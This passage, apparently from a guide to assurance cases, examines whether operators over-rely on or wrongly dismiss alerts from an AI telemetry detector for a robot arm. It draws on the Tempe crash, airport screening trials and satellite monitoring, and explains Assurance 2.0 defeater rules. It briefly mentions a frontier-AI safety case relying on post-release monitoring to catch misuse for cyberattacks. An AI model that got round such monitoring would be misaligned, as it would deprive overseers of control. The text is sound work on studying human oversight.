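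Less searching is not always harmful. In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that people who can rely on a tool for one part of a task sensibly turn their attention to other parts. For example, a doctor might spend less time scanning each frame and more time exposing hidden areas of the bowel wall. They call this skill reallocation, and consider it unsafe only if the organisation fails to preserve the skills people need when the tool is absent or wrong. The robot arm's operators could likewise spend less time on the measurements the AI handles well. This is a good reason for the node's evidence to include counts of missed anomalies as well as skipped checks.

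### A trained operator in Tempe

A company can prepare its operators extensively and still have no answer to the doubt. On 18 March 2018, a test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An automated driving system under development by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group controlled the car, and an operator sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. The contributing causes it lists include Uber's ineffective oversight of operators and its lack of adequate mechanisms to deal with their complacency.

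The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian or correctly predicted her path. It sounded no alert until 0.2 seconds before the impact, partly because engineers had programmed it to wait a second before reacting to an emergency, in case of a false alarm. The operator therefore had no warning from the system for nearly all of the time in which she could have acted. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond. The operator was streaming a television show, and spent almost a third of the trip looking down towards her phone. Earlier that evening, on the same stretch of road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break.

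Her training had been thorough. Uber's course lasted at least three weeks and included closed-track practice with motorised dummies standing in for pedestrians, some of them jaywalking. Trainees had to pass a written test and a driving test, then work alongside a mentor. The NTSB found that neither her experience nor her knowledge of the system was a factor in the crash.

Uber also had counter-evidence in its own records. Between April 2017 and February 2018, managers who reviewed video from cameras inside the cars caught 18 operators breaking the ban on phones. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. The managers usually checked the video only after someone had reported a possible offence, so they may have missed many other violations. Uber treated these cases as breaches of discipline, but in a safety case with an over-reliance defeater, they would have been evidence for the defeater.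 During the same period, Uber removed the second person from each car, which left nobody to notice a distracted operator.

The NTSB regards such long distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency. One crash can't show how common the behaviour was, and people also use phones in cars with no automation. The case is stronger evidence about Uber's safeguards, because the operator watched television despite training, a written ban and cameras.

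### From manuals to planted failures

The usual answers to an over-reliance defeater differ greatly in what they can establish. This table ranks them from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Training manual | The organisation has written an instruction. | Whether anyone follows it |
| Attendance record | Certain operators received the instruction. | What they do on a quiet shift months later |
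| Attention monitoring | Operators look at the telemetry during real work. | Whether they recognise an anomaly and act on it |
| Periods without the detector | Operators can still find anomalies unaided. | Whether they search as well when the detector is on |
| Simulator trial with planted detector failures | Operators find anomalies while the detector is on and silent. | Whether they do the same on real shifts |

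A training manual is too weak as evidence to answer the defeater, because it would read the same whether every operator obeyed it or none did. Even people who know an instruction well may ignore it. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) quotes an email from Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, who tested the company's Autopilot in 2016. He had become so comfortable that he missed his exits while absorbed in emails and calls, and added, "I know, I know, not a recommended use". The manual still belongs in the argument for the robot arm, because without a written procedure nobody could say what counts as skipping a check.

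An attendance record shows that particular people received the instruction, and a test result shows that they understood it. The Tempe operator had both the training and the knowledge, so neither record should resolve a doubt about behaviour.

Attention monitoring provides evidence from real work. For the robot arm, the software could record which telemetry each operator opened before a manoeuvre and for how long. The records are useful only if someone examines them, as the unwatched video in Uber's cars showed. After the crash, Uber installed cameras that alert the operator and send a report to a supervisor when the operator looks away for several seconds. It also put a second person back in each car. The NTSB concluded only that these changes "begin" to address the deficiencies.

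Alerts about inattention can also fail. Kahn and colleagues describe the first fatal US crash involving Autopilot, in 2016, in which the driver had been watching a film and had ignored several warnings to keep his hands on the wheel. In December 2023, Tesla recalled two million cars and sent them a software update that made warnings more prominent and suspended drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. Drivers received optional written notes about the update but no training. Within months, the US road safety regulator began investigating the update. Monitoring attention also can't detect strong automation bias, because the operator does look at the evidence.

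Periods without the detector rank higher because they measure how many anomalies operators find, which is what the counterclaim is about. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals schedule such periods, in routine work or simulation, and audit performance with and without AI as separate indicators. The periods would then counter skill loss as well as provide evidence. The robot arm's operators could work on recorded telemetry, so no live manoeuvre would have to go ahead without the detector.

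Designers can also try to make over-reliance harder by adding friction. Jovchevski and colleagues propose doing this with "reflection machines", which encourage users to think critically about a system's recommendations. A silent detector makes no recommendation, so the robot arm's display would have to add friction at some other point. For example, operators could make a provisional decision before the display shows the AI's result, as suggested for mammogram readers. The team would then need to test whether this helped operators find more anomalies or only added clicks.

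### What the EU AI Act asks for

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, on human oversight, calls this problem automation bias. It requires providers of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk to enable the people overseeing those systems to remain aware of the possible tendency to rely too much on their output. *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, a 2025 legal paper, describes this as a duty to "enable awareness". Article 14 sets no limit on how much operators may over-rely on a system and does not require anyone to measure it.

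The duty does not apply yet. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force six days earlier and postponed it. The wording of Article 14 did not change. Under the amended *Article 113*, the duty will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems in the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products that Annex I covers.

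*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, a guide to the amendments, explains that most of the Act's high-risk rules will no longer apply directly to AI in machines. The European Commission must instead write equivalent requirements, including those on human oversight, into the EU's machinery rules.

A provider could probably meet much of the awareness duty with clear warnings, a suitable display and good instructions. In a safety case, these are among the weakest answers to the doubt, near the top of the table. The Tempe operator's training had covered the system's limitations, but she was not paying attention. A team that complies with Article 14 should therefore keep the over-reliance defeater open until it has evidence of how operators behave.

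### The node with its evidence attached

For the robot arm, the strongest single piece of evidence would be a simulator trial in which operators meet anomalies that the detector has missed. The argument might look like the following invented example. MDA has not reported such a trial.

- **Claim:** operators still find the anomalies that the AI misses.
  - **Defeater:** unless they skip parts of their review because the AI is silent (in full above).
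    - **Counterclaim:** after three months with the AI, operators find a share of its misses no more than 5 percentage points below that of operators without it.
      - **Evidence:** results of a simulator trial with planted detector failures and two randomly assigned groups.
        - **Doubt:** but the operators expected the detector to fail.
        - **Doubt:** but the planted anomalies were easier to find than the ones the detector really misses.
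        - **Doubt:** but the comparison group had already worked with the AI.

The hardest doubt to remove is whether operators behave in a trial as they do at work. People who know they are being tested for over-reliance will probably look more carefully than usual. Planting many failures adds to this problem because, as NTSB notes from earlier research, people are worse at detecting the failures of a system that seldom fails. A trial in which the detector misses something every ten minutes would teach operators to distrust it, and could make them appear far more vigilant than they really are. The team should spread a few failures over many ordinary sessions, and tell participants beforehand only that some sessions will contain faults.

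The team can address the second doubt by using anomalies that the detector missed in testing. Engineers who invent faults for the trial may choose obvious ones, while the mammogram studies suggest that what a detector misses is often hard for people to spot too. To address the third doubt, the team needs a comparison group of people who have never used the AI, because the Polish result suggests that a few months of use could distort the baseline.

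The trial must also be large enough. Suppose operators find 60 per cent of the planted anomalies both with and without the AI. To have an 80 per cent chance of ruling out a difference of more than 5 percentage points, using a one-sided test at the 5 per cent level, the trial would need almost 1,200 planted failures in each group. Ruling out a difference of more than 15 points would require about 130 in each group. Ten operators could supply 130 if each met one planted failure a week for 13 weeks, although the team would need somewhat more because one person's responses tend to be similar.

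The looser limit may be acceptable if the detector is good. With a recall of 0.95, a 15-point increase in the share of anomalies that operators miss when the detector is silent adds 0.75 points to the joint miss rate. With a recall of 0.80, it adds 3 points, which could cancel much of the benefit. The team should choose the limit from this calculation and write it into the node before the trial starts. If it relaxes the limit after seeing the results, a reviewer will reasonably suspect that it chose the limit to fit them.

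The test is also harder to run with a small team of operators. The node concerns operators who have gone three months without a known miss, but an operator who finds the first planted failure has now seen the AI miss something. Strictly, only each operator's first planted failure tests the node, and MDA is unlikely to have 130 operators for each group. Later failures are still informative, but they probably make over-reliance look rarer than it is. A bad result would therefore confirm the defeater, but a good result would need support from records of how thoroughly the same operators review telemetry on real shifts.

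## What evidence can answer the doubt that operators dismiss true detections?

An operator can dismiss a true detection only after the detector has raised a correct alert, so evidence about dismissal has to come from correct alerts. In the robot arm example, the node expresses the doubt that, during shifts with more than five false alarms, operators fail to respond to more than 5 per cent of true detections within two minutes because most earlier alerts were false.

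A team could try to remove the stated cause by showing that most alerts are true. When anomalies are rare, this is much harder than a detector's test results suggest.

### Why most alerts can be false

Statisticians call the share of alerts that are true the positive predictive value. It depends on how common anomalies are as well as on the detector. If *p* is the share of telemetry windows that contain an anomaly, *r* is recall and *s* is specificity, then:

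Share of true alerts = *r* × *p* / (*r* × *p* + (1 − *s*) × (1 − *p*))

In an invented example, a detector checks 100,000 windows, of which 100 contain an anomaly. With a recall of 95 per cent, it raises 95 true alerts. With a specificity of 99 per cent, it also raises 999 false alerts on the 99,900 normal windows, so only about 9 per cent of its alerts are true.

Perfect recall would hardly help, since it would add only five true alerts. But if specificity rises from 99 to 99.9 per cent, the false alerts fall to about 100, and about 49 per cent of alerts are true. Operators then receive 195 alerts instead of 1,094, although the change in specificity looks trivial in a test report.

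The combinatorial tests of MDA's detector seem to have included at most fifteen normal cases. A detector with 99 per cent specificity would get through fifteen such cases without a false alert 86 per cent of the time, and one with 99.9 per cent specificity would do so 98.5 per cent of the time. Even a perfect result would reveal little about how often operators will see false alerts. A test needs several hundred normal windows to tell these two detectors apart.

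### How false alerts change responses

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested 32 students in four groups. Each student used a joystick to keep a drifting ball on target while judging whether a gauge's reading had left a safe range. Such failures occurred in 40 of the 80 trials. One group worked unaided, the second heard a spoken alert that was always right, the third heard one that gave 32 false alarms, and the fourth heard one that missed 32 of the 40 failures.

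| Alerting aid | True alerts the students accepted | Response time after a true alert |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.91 seconds (the same failures, with no alert) |
| Always right | 96% | 0.41 seconds |
| 32 false alarms | 93% | 1.69 seconds |
| 32 misses | 100% | 0.37 seconds |

A count of dismissed alerts would barely have shown the effect of the false alarms, which was much clearer in response times. Students took longer to respond to a true alert from the unreliable aid than unaided students took to notice the failure themselves. Dixon and colleagues infer that the students with the aid checked the gauge again before accepting the alert. A safety team would welcome that check if there is time for it, which is one reason the node has a two-minute limit.

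The students had an easier task than the arm's operators would. More than half of the alerts from the aid that gave false alarms were true, and the experimenters had told the students which kind of error to expect.

Airport security is a closer comparison because professionals there search for rare threats using a machine that marks possible explosives on X-ray images. Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger (2020), in *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance*, tested 122 screeners on a simulated checkpoint. CASRA's *Science & Security* (2021), the newsletter of the Swiss research centre behind the study, describes the three settings.

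| Machine's recall | Machine's false-alarm rate | Share of alerts that were true | Share of alerts the screeners followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 86% | 20% | 30% | 28% |
| 60% | 5% | 50% | 48% |
| 21% | 5% | 30% | 32% |

The screeners followed alerts about as often as alerts were true. They followed correct alerts more often than false ones, so they weren't ignoring alerts at random. But with the first setting they ignored about half of the correct alerts on bare explosives, which lack the wires and detonator of a complete bomb and can look like harmless organic material. The machine alone marked 86 per cent of the bare explosives, but the screeners would have caught only about 57 per cent even if they had found every one the machine missed.

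The machine still helped operators a great deal because they struggled to detect bare explosives unaided. A detector can therefore be useful even when operators dismiss many of its true detections, but those dismissals can still defeat a claim that it reduces risk by a specific amount.

CASRA estimates that one or two in a hundred images at a real checkpoint contain explosives, nearly all of them simulated for testing. At that rate, only 4 to 8 per cent of alerts from a machine with the first setting would be true. If screeners still matched their responses to the share of true alerts, they would dismiss even more alerts than they did in the trial.

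A later trial had a better result. Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, tested 112 screeners with a machine that marked 75 per cent of the bombs. The screeners found between 90 and 93 per cent of them. These were complete bombs, which trained screeners recognise well without help, and 60 per cent of the machine's alerts were correct. The two trials suggest that operators dismiss true alerts most when they cannot confirm them by looking, which is also when a detector is most useful. A trial for the robot arm should therefore include subtle anomalies that operators usually miss unaided.

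The British mammogram trial fits this pattern, since the program's correct marks barely reduced the share of those cancers that readers missed.

Two other findings from the 2025 trial affect what a team should measure. The screeners rated their trust in the machine at about 3 on a seven-point scale, although they used its correct alerts well, so a trust questionnaire would have been a poor substitute for observing their behavior. They also missed more knives, by about 8 percentage points, when the machine marked a harmless area of a bag that had a knife elsewhere in it. An alert about the robot arm could likewise point to a temperature when the fault is in a motor. An operator who checked the temperature record, found nothing wrong and cleared the alert would have dismissed a true detection despite following the procedure.

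### Reports from satellite control rooms

Satellite operators already use AI monitors on telemetry, and false alerts are one of their main complaints. The German Space Operations Center has run a monitor called ATHMoS on two satellites since 2022, covering more than 1,000 measurements. Helmsauer, Del Moro and colleagues (2025) report in *AI-based Novelty Detection in Space Operations* that ATHMoS found all the relevant anomalies in the period they analysed. Their priority now is to reduce false alerts.

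Engineers at the centre can relabel an alert as normal. Once someone has verified the new label, ATHMoS uses it in the next round of training, which can be the same night. After enough similar labels have accumulated, the monitor classes such behaviour as normal automatically. This should spare the engineers many pointless alerts. But if they wrongly dismiss a true detection as normal and verification does not catch the mistake, the monitor may stop reporting that fault. Its recall would then fall, and operators would receive no alert when the fault recurred.

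Operators could easily have dismissed a true detection in a case at EUMETSAT, which operates Europe's weather satellites. In November 2020 a temperature sensor on the outside of the Sentinel-3A satellite began to come loose. Trollope, Van Der Steichel and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Machine Learning Analysis of Satellite HKTM*, ran a detection algorithm over the sensor's data and found that it flagged the change from the start, whereas the fault became obvious by ordinary methods only on 16 May 2022, eighteen months later.

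Trollope and colleagues doubt that the early warning would have done any good. The readings soon returned to their usual range, and spacecraft often warm slightly with age, so an engineer would probably have ignored the alert. The engineer might well also have added the odd readings to the training data, which would have hidden similar ones later. This is a judgement in hindsight by people who know the work, not a record of an actual dismissal. It is believable partly because they are criticising their own team's likely behaviour.

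They also separate novelty from anomaly. A reading can differ from everything in the training data and still be harmless. They call a detector "paranoid" to the extent that experts would consider its alerts normal. The dismissal node needs the same distinction, because if the team counts every novel reading as a true detection, engineers who sensibly clear harmless ones will appear to be dismissing correct alerts.

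### Logs, trials and planted alerts

To answer the defeater node, the team needs evidence that operators respond to at least 95 per cent of true detections within two minutes on shifts with more than five false alarms. Logs of real alerts are the easiest evidence to obtain. They record which alerts operators opened, when they opened them and which they cleared, under real workloads and with real consequences.

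However, logs may contain too few true detections. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, the team would need 59 true detections with no dismissals to conclude that the dismissal rate is below 5 per cent. Operators whose true dismissal rate is 2 per cent would have only a 30 per cent chance of dismissing none of the 59. To give them an 80 per cent chance of passing, the team would need about 234 true detections and could allow up to six dismissals.

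The log also depends on the operators' own verdicts, which is a less obvious weakness. If an engineer had cleared the first alerts about the Sentinel-3A sensor, the log would have counted them as correctly handled false alarms until May 2022. Wrong dismissals therefore make the record look better as long as nobody notices them. A second engineer could review a random sample of cleared alerts without seeing the original verdicts, and the team could recheck old alerts whenever a fault is discovered. The second engineer may find the same anomaly just as unconvincing, so these checks would not catch every error.

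In a simulator, the experimenters know which alerts are true and can supply as many as they need. Including enough false ones is harder. In the 2025 screening trial, 24 per cent of the images contained a threat, compared with 2 to 4 per cent at airports even with planted images and covert tests. Huegli and colleagues chose the higher figure to get enough data, and they acknowledge that rarer threats could make detection worse. If only 9 per cent of the detector's alerts are true, a realistic trial with 234 true alerts needs about 2,500 false ones. At five minutes per alert, that is roughly 225 hours of work, or 11 hours for each of 20 operators. This is expensive but feasible, though the team would need more alerts because each person's responses tend to be similar.

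Planted test cases have known answers and are given during real shifts. Many airports use threat image projection, which inserts pictures of weapons and bombs into X-ray images of passengers' bags. When a screener reports a planted threat, the system reveals the test, and the screener inspects the bag again without the inserted picture. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at one airport over four years. They compared the scores with results from 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint.

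Screeners who scored higher on the planted images also did better in the covert tests. Each additional standard deviation in score multiplied the odds of finding the real item by about one and a half. But screeners found 79 per cent of the real items and a larger share of the planted threats, so the scores overstated how often they detected real items. Some planted images may be too easy to spot. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, found that about one in six looks artificial, for example because a bomb lies at an odd angle to everything around it. They estimate that removing the badly aligned images would raise the miss rate only from 11.7 to 12.8 per cent, so artificial appearance probably isn't the main problem. Screeners may also recognise images they have seen before.

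The machines at that airport had no automated explosives detection, so the results concern noticing a threat, not dismissing an alert. To adapt the method to the robot arm, engineers would insert recorded anomalies into the data that feed both the detector and the display. The operator's response would be evidence about dismissal if the detector raised an alert, and about over-reliance if it did not. The display would have to reveal the test before any stop command reached the arm, then show the real telemetry again in case something had gone wrong in the meantime.

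Planted alerts also change the conditions the team wants to measure. If engineers added 100 anomalies to the 100,000 windows in the earlier example, the share of true alerts would rise from 9 to 16 per cent. Operators may dismiss fewer alerts as a result, and airports use planted threats partly to keep screeners alert. But the results would then apply only while the planting continued.

Planted tests also give a poor measure of individual operators unless each operator takes many of them. Buser and colleagues found that a moderately reliable score for one screener required between 93 and 189 tests, depending on the period. An operator who met one planted alert a week would need about two years to reach 93. The team should therefore pool the results rather than use them to rank operators.

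| Evidence | What it can establish | Main doubt it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Alert logs | What operators do with alerts on real shifts | Some of the "false" alerts they cleared may have been true. |
| Simulator trial | The dismissal rate when the answers are known | Alerts may be true more often than in service, and operators know they are in a trial. |
| Planted alerts | Responses to known anomalies during real work | The anomalies may be too easy or familiar, and planting makes true alerts more common. |

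For the robot arm, a simulator trial could provide the main result and planted alerts could check whether it holds at work. The finished branch might look like this invented example:

- **Defeater:** unless operators dismiss more than 5 per cent of true detections because most earlier alerts were false.
  - **Counterclaim:** they respond to at least 95 per cent within two minutes.
    - **Evidence:** a simulator trial with 234 true alerts and about 2,500 false ones, in which operators dismissed four true alerts.
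      - **Doubt:** but the anomalies were easy to confirm.
        - **Answer:** at least half were of kinds that operators usually miss unaided, and operators dismissed no more of these than of the others.
      - **Doubt:** but the operators knew they were in a trial.
        - **Answer:** they dismissed one of 60 planted alerts on real shifts.
          - **Doubt:** but they may have recognised the planted anomalies. (Residual)

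The 60 planted alerts are too few to support the counterclaim alone, because a sample with one dismissal has to include at least 93. They are still useful, since they would probably have revealed a large difference between operators' behaviour in the trial and at work. Accepting the residual doubt is reasonable only if the engineers keep replacing the planted anomalies.

### When a remedy for dismissal encourages over-reliance

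Suppose the trial goes badly and operators dismiss 12 per cent of true detections. The obvious remedy, raising the detector's alert threshold so that it reports only stronger signs of trouble, would also make it miss more real threats. The first two settings in the 2020 screening trial illustrate this trade-off. Both machines were about equally good at telling explosives from harmless objects and differed mainly in their thresholds. With the higher threshold, screeners followed 48 per cent of alerts instead of 28, but the machine missed 40 per cent of the explosives instead of 14.

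The same trade-off can make the robot arm safer or less safe, depending on what operators do when the detector raises no alarm. In this invented example, operators without the detector miss 20 per cent of anomalies.

| | Recall | True detections dismissed | Undetected anomalies the operators also miss | Joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original threshold | 95% | 12% | 50% | 13.9% |
| Higher threshold, same checking | 80% | 3% | 50% | 12.4% |
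| Higher threshold, less checking | 80% | 3% | 70% | 16.4% |

The higher threshold cuts dismissal by three-quarters, but the overall gain is small and becomes a loss if operators check less. A team that looked only at the dismissal node would record a success in both cases.

Some evidence suggests that operators might check less if a team removes false alarms, although false alarms are a wasteful way to keep people watching. In the experiment by Dixon and colleagues, the students whose aid gave many false alarms kept watching the gauge even when the aid was silent, and their joystick control suffered. In the earlier *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues tracked pilots' eyes and found that frequent false alarms also drew their attention to the raw data.

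EUMETSAT's team tried the opposite adjustment by giving its algorithm an extra input, the change in a reading's average since the previous orbit. The algorithm became much more sensitive but also produced more unwanted alerts, so the team left the input switched off.

Another remedy is to press operators to accept alerts. Where fewer than half of alerts are true, Hügli and colleagues recommend giving screeners clear instructions on how to respond. CASRA suggests sending every bag with an alert to a second search, either automatically or by instructing screeners to do so. This is feasible if the machine raises false alarms on 5 per cent of bags, but not if it does so on 20 per cent. It works partly because the second search uses another method, such as testing for traces of explosive. The first screener may doubt the alert but must still pass it on and examine the image for threats the machine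 has missed.

Operators of a robot arm may have no such second method. If they must stop the arm at every alert, the detector in the earlier example would cause 999 needless stops for every 95 justified ones. Operators who must obey every alert also have less reason to examine the telemetry themselves and could lose the habit. A safer rule would require a second operator to open the telemetry and record a reason before anyone clears an alert.

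Performance targets can create the same pressure less openly. Some airports reward or penalise screeners according to their scores on planted images. If MDA did this with planted alerts, operators could get a perfect score by accepting every alert, unless the score also counted unnecessary stops.

The best remedy is to make the detector better at separating real anomalies from harmless readings, which can reduce false alerts without lowering recall. In one test, EUMETSAT's algorithm compared new temperatures with old ones and flagged all 5,198 readings, because the satellite had warmed with age. After the engineers corrected for the expected warming, it flagged 461, only one of them in the most serious category. The correction needs checking too, since it could hide a slow fault that resembles ageing. If it works well, operators will see fewer false alerts and may become more likely to assume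 that nothing is wrong when the detector raises no alert.

The argument for the robot arm should therefore show how a remedy for one defeater affects the other. If the team raises the threshold, it adds a claim beneath the dismissal node that the new threshold keeps dismissals below 5 per cent. It then attaches a defeater to that claim: "unless, with fewer alerts, operators skip more of their manual review". This defeater refers to the existing over-reliance node, which the team marks as undeveloped again because its evidence came from operators working with the old threshold. The node stays undeveloped until the team has results for the new threshold. The team also repeats the recall test, because the detector now misses more.

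The team should also reopen the dismissal node after introducing a course that warns operators about the detector's misses, because the course may improve their manual review but make them doubt the detector's alerts. The team may be able to answer some of these doubts quickly. In the student experiment, the group whose aid missed most failures still accepted every true alert and responded fast, which suggests that experiencing misses need not weaken people's responses to alerts. But those students knew that their aid never gave false alarms, and the arm's operators will not have that assurance.

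Testing dismissal and over-reliance in the same sessions would save work and prevent a misleading result. If the team measured dismissal at a high threshold and over-reliance at a low one, both nodes could pass even though no single threshold satisfied both. One trial with planted true alerts and planted misses, all at the threshold intended for service, would give both the dismissal rate and the operators' miss rate. The team could then calculate the joint miss rate for the system it plans to use.

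## When does a defeater count as answered, and for how long?

A trial can show how often operators dismissed alerts or overlooked anomalies, but someone still has to decide whether the result settles the doubt. Assurance 2.0 has explicit rules for what follows from that decision. Every claim, including the claim a defeater makes, is true, false or unsupported. "Unsupported" means that the argument does not yet establish the claim either way. Bloomfield and colleagues apply the rules from the bottom of the diagram upwards:

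- A claim with nothing beneath it is unsupported, unless the authors have designated and justified it as an assumption. It then counts as true.
- A claim that rests on other claims is true if all of them are true. Otherwise it is unsupported.
- A defeater that is false has no effect on its target.
- A defeater that is true or unsupported makes its target unsupported, whatever other support the target has.

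The last rule covers open doubts, which nobody has finished investigating, and sustained doubts, which an investigation has confirmed. A claim needs all the claims beneath it, so one unsupported claim near the bottom makes every claim above it unsupported, including the top one.

### One doubt refuted and one still open

Suppose the top claim for the robot arm is that operators miss fewer anomalies with the AI than they did without it. This claim rests on three others, each with its own evidence. A trial has refuted the defeater about over-reliance, but nobody has investigated the one about dismissal.

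| Node | Value | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Claim: the AI detects at least 95 per cent of anomalies | True | Test results support it. |
| Defeater: operators over-rely on the AI | False | The trial refuted it. |
| Claim: operators still find the anomalies the AI misses | True | It has evidence, and its defeater is false. |
| Defeater: operators dismiss too many true detections | Unsupported | It has no argument beneath it. |
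| Claim: operators respond to at least 95 per cent of true detections | Unsupported | The open defeater overrides its evidence. |
| Top claim: operators miss fewer anomalies with the AI | Unsupported | One of the three claims beneath it is unsupported. |

If the team then runs a dismissal trial and finds that operators dismiss 12 per cent of true detections, the dismissal defeater becomes true, but the claims above it stay unsupported. A manager has to look at the defeater itself to tell a known problem from a question nobody has studied, because the top claim is unsupported in both cases. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity.

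A sustained defeater may not contradict its target exactly, so it does not usually make the target false. Bloomfield and colleagues call such a defeater exploratory. The dismissal defeater, for example, concerns only shifts with more than five false alarms. Operators could dismiss too many alerts on those shifts and still respond to 95 per cent overall.

An exact defeater is the negation of its target, so exactly one of the two is true. "Operators respond to fewer than 95 per cent of true detections" is the exact defeater of the response claim. The software cannot reliably recognise a negation in ordinary language, so the case's authors have to mark the defeater as exact.

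Even when a claim is false, the claim above it is unsupported but not necessarily false. Suppose operators dismiss 6 per cent of true detections, so the response claim is false. If the AI's recall is 95 per cent and operators miss half of what it misses, the joint miss rate is 8.2 per cent. If operators missed 10 per cent without the AI, the top claim is still true. Inferring that a conclusion is false because one of its premises is false is a fallacy called denying the antecedent.

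A team can refute a doubt with an exact defeater but not with an exploratory one. Suppose someone attaches an exploratory defeater to the over-reliance node, objecting that the reports of skipped checks came from an older display. Under the rules, this can only make the node unsupported, and an unsupported defeater still blocks the claim it attacks. To refute the node, the team needs evidence that contradicts it, or an exact defeater stating that the share of the AI's misses that operators find is at most 5 percentage points lower with the AI than without it. If the trial supports this statement, the over-reliance node is false.

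A reviewer can reopen the case by adding a single note to that trial, such as "but the operators expected the detector to fail". Until someone answers the note, the exact defeater is unsupported, and so are the over-reliance node, the claim that node attacks and the top claim. When Bloomfield and colleagues published these rules in 2024, their software could not yet apply the rules for refutation, so a team using it would have had to trace such effects by hand.

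### Can any study refute a doubt about people?

Before a trial can refute anything, its result has to be much more likely if operators respond well than if they do not. Bloomfield and colleagues give a measure of this, due to Good, which compares the probability of the evidence *E* if a claim *C* is true with its probability if the claim is false:

log (P(*E* | *C*) / P(*E* | not *C*))

The claim counts as true if the value is strongly positive, unsupported if it is near zero, and false if it is strongly negative. A training manual is equally likely to exist whether the claim is true or false, so the ratio is 1 and its logarithm is zero. The dismissal trial, which allows up to six dismissals in 234 true alerts, discriminates much better. Operators with an underlying dismissal rate of 2 per cent have an 80 per cent chance of passing, and those with a rate of 5 per cent have about a 5 per cent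 chance, so a pass is about 16 times as likely from the better group. Bloomfield and colleagues don't insist on numbers, and many teams will only be able to judge roughly whether the evidence discriminates.

A defeater about people can be answered even though no study can prove that operators will never err, because the node states a tolerable error rate. A large enough trial can show that the real rate is probably below it, and the safety argument already allows for the alerts that operators still dismiss.

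Assurance 2.0 asks for "indefeasible" confidence, which means that no credible new information would change the judgement. One objection is that new information about people is nearly always credible, since next year's operators may be less careful than this year's. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, accept that indefeasible assurance still leaves some uncertainty about the world and the evidence. It is sensible to limit claims about human behaviour to the staff, workload and software that the trial covered. A later change of staff then raises a new question without showing that the old answer was wrong.

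### Refute, change or accept

Refutation is the best outcome for a defeater. If the trial supports the doubt instead, the team has to change the system or the argument, or accept the risk.

Sometimes the team can answer a defeater by changing only the argument. If operators dismiss 6 per cent of true detections, the team can claim a response rate of 94 per cent and show that the joint miss rate is still below the old 10 per cent. If they dismiss 12 per cent, the joint miss rate is 13.9 per cent. Rewording the argument can't honestly support the top claim at that rate, so the team has to change the detector, the display or the way operators work.

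After the change, Assurance 2.0 lets authors mark the defeater as "addressed". The defeater and the argument beneath it then stay in the diagram as a comment and no longer affect the values of other nodes. Because the comment describes a system that no longer exists, Bloomfield and colleagues suggest, as an alternative, rewriting the argument beneath the defeater so that it refutes the doubt for the new system.

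To accept the risk, the people writing the case designate the defeater as residual and justify their decision. The rules then give it the value false, so "operators dismiss more than 5 per cent of true detections" counts as false in the rest of the argument, although nobody has shown this and it may be true. The value means that people have decided to proceed despite the doubt. Anyone who relies on a closed case should therefore ask for the list of residual doubts, because the top claim looks the same with or without them.

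Bloomfield and Rushby restrict what a team may accept. They sort residual doubts into four classes:

- **Significant:** the doubt poses a risk above the threshold for concern, so the team must treat it as an ordinary defeater.
- **Minor:** one such doubt is below the threshold, but many together might exceed it.
- **Manageable:** a group of minor doubts that stays below the threshold in both number and combined severity.
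- **Negligible:** even many similar doubts together are below the threshold.

A finished assurance case may contain only negligible doubts and manageable groups of minor ones. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example of a minor doubt, a human reviewer has to judge whether some code is safe because a program cannot, and the reviewer may get it wrong. Ten such reviews might be acceptable, but not a hundred.

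Doubts about the robot arm's operators can be classified by how much the joint miss rate would rise if they were correct. Suppose operators dismiss 5 per cent of true detections and the joint miss rate is 7.25 per cent, a margin of 2.75 points below the old rate of 10 per cent. A doubt that the real dismissal rate is 8 per cent is significant, because that rate would raise the joint miss rate to 10.1 per cent and remove the whole benefit. A doubt about one rare type of alert that makes up 0.5 per cent of true detections may be minor, because the joint miss rate would rise by less than half a point even if operators dismissed every alert of that type. However, seven doubts of that size, about different types of alert, could together use up the margin.

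Some risks are harder to calculate. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, applied Assurance 2.0 to an argument that an advanced AI model would not help people carry out cyberattacks. They found that Assurance 2.0 requires a risk assessment for each residual doubt but apparently gives no method for doing one. Their argument relied on monitoring to catch new kinds of attack after release. One doubt was whether the monitoring would be fast enough, and they found that risk hard to assess because nobody can describe an unknown attack in advance.

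Similarly, in the robot arm example, a team might accept some residual doubt about operators dismissing alerts because a supervisor reviews the cleared alerts every month. But most of those alerts will be false, so the supervisor may become as dismissive as the operators. The assurance case therefore needs another defeater for the monthly review.

### What GSN leaves to experts

GSN has no "unsupported" value, so a goal is either true or refuted. According to the GSN standard, how far a refutation spreads is "a matter for expert judgement", and authors will more often rework the argument at that point. Practitioners also choose whether to keep the challenges in the finished case.

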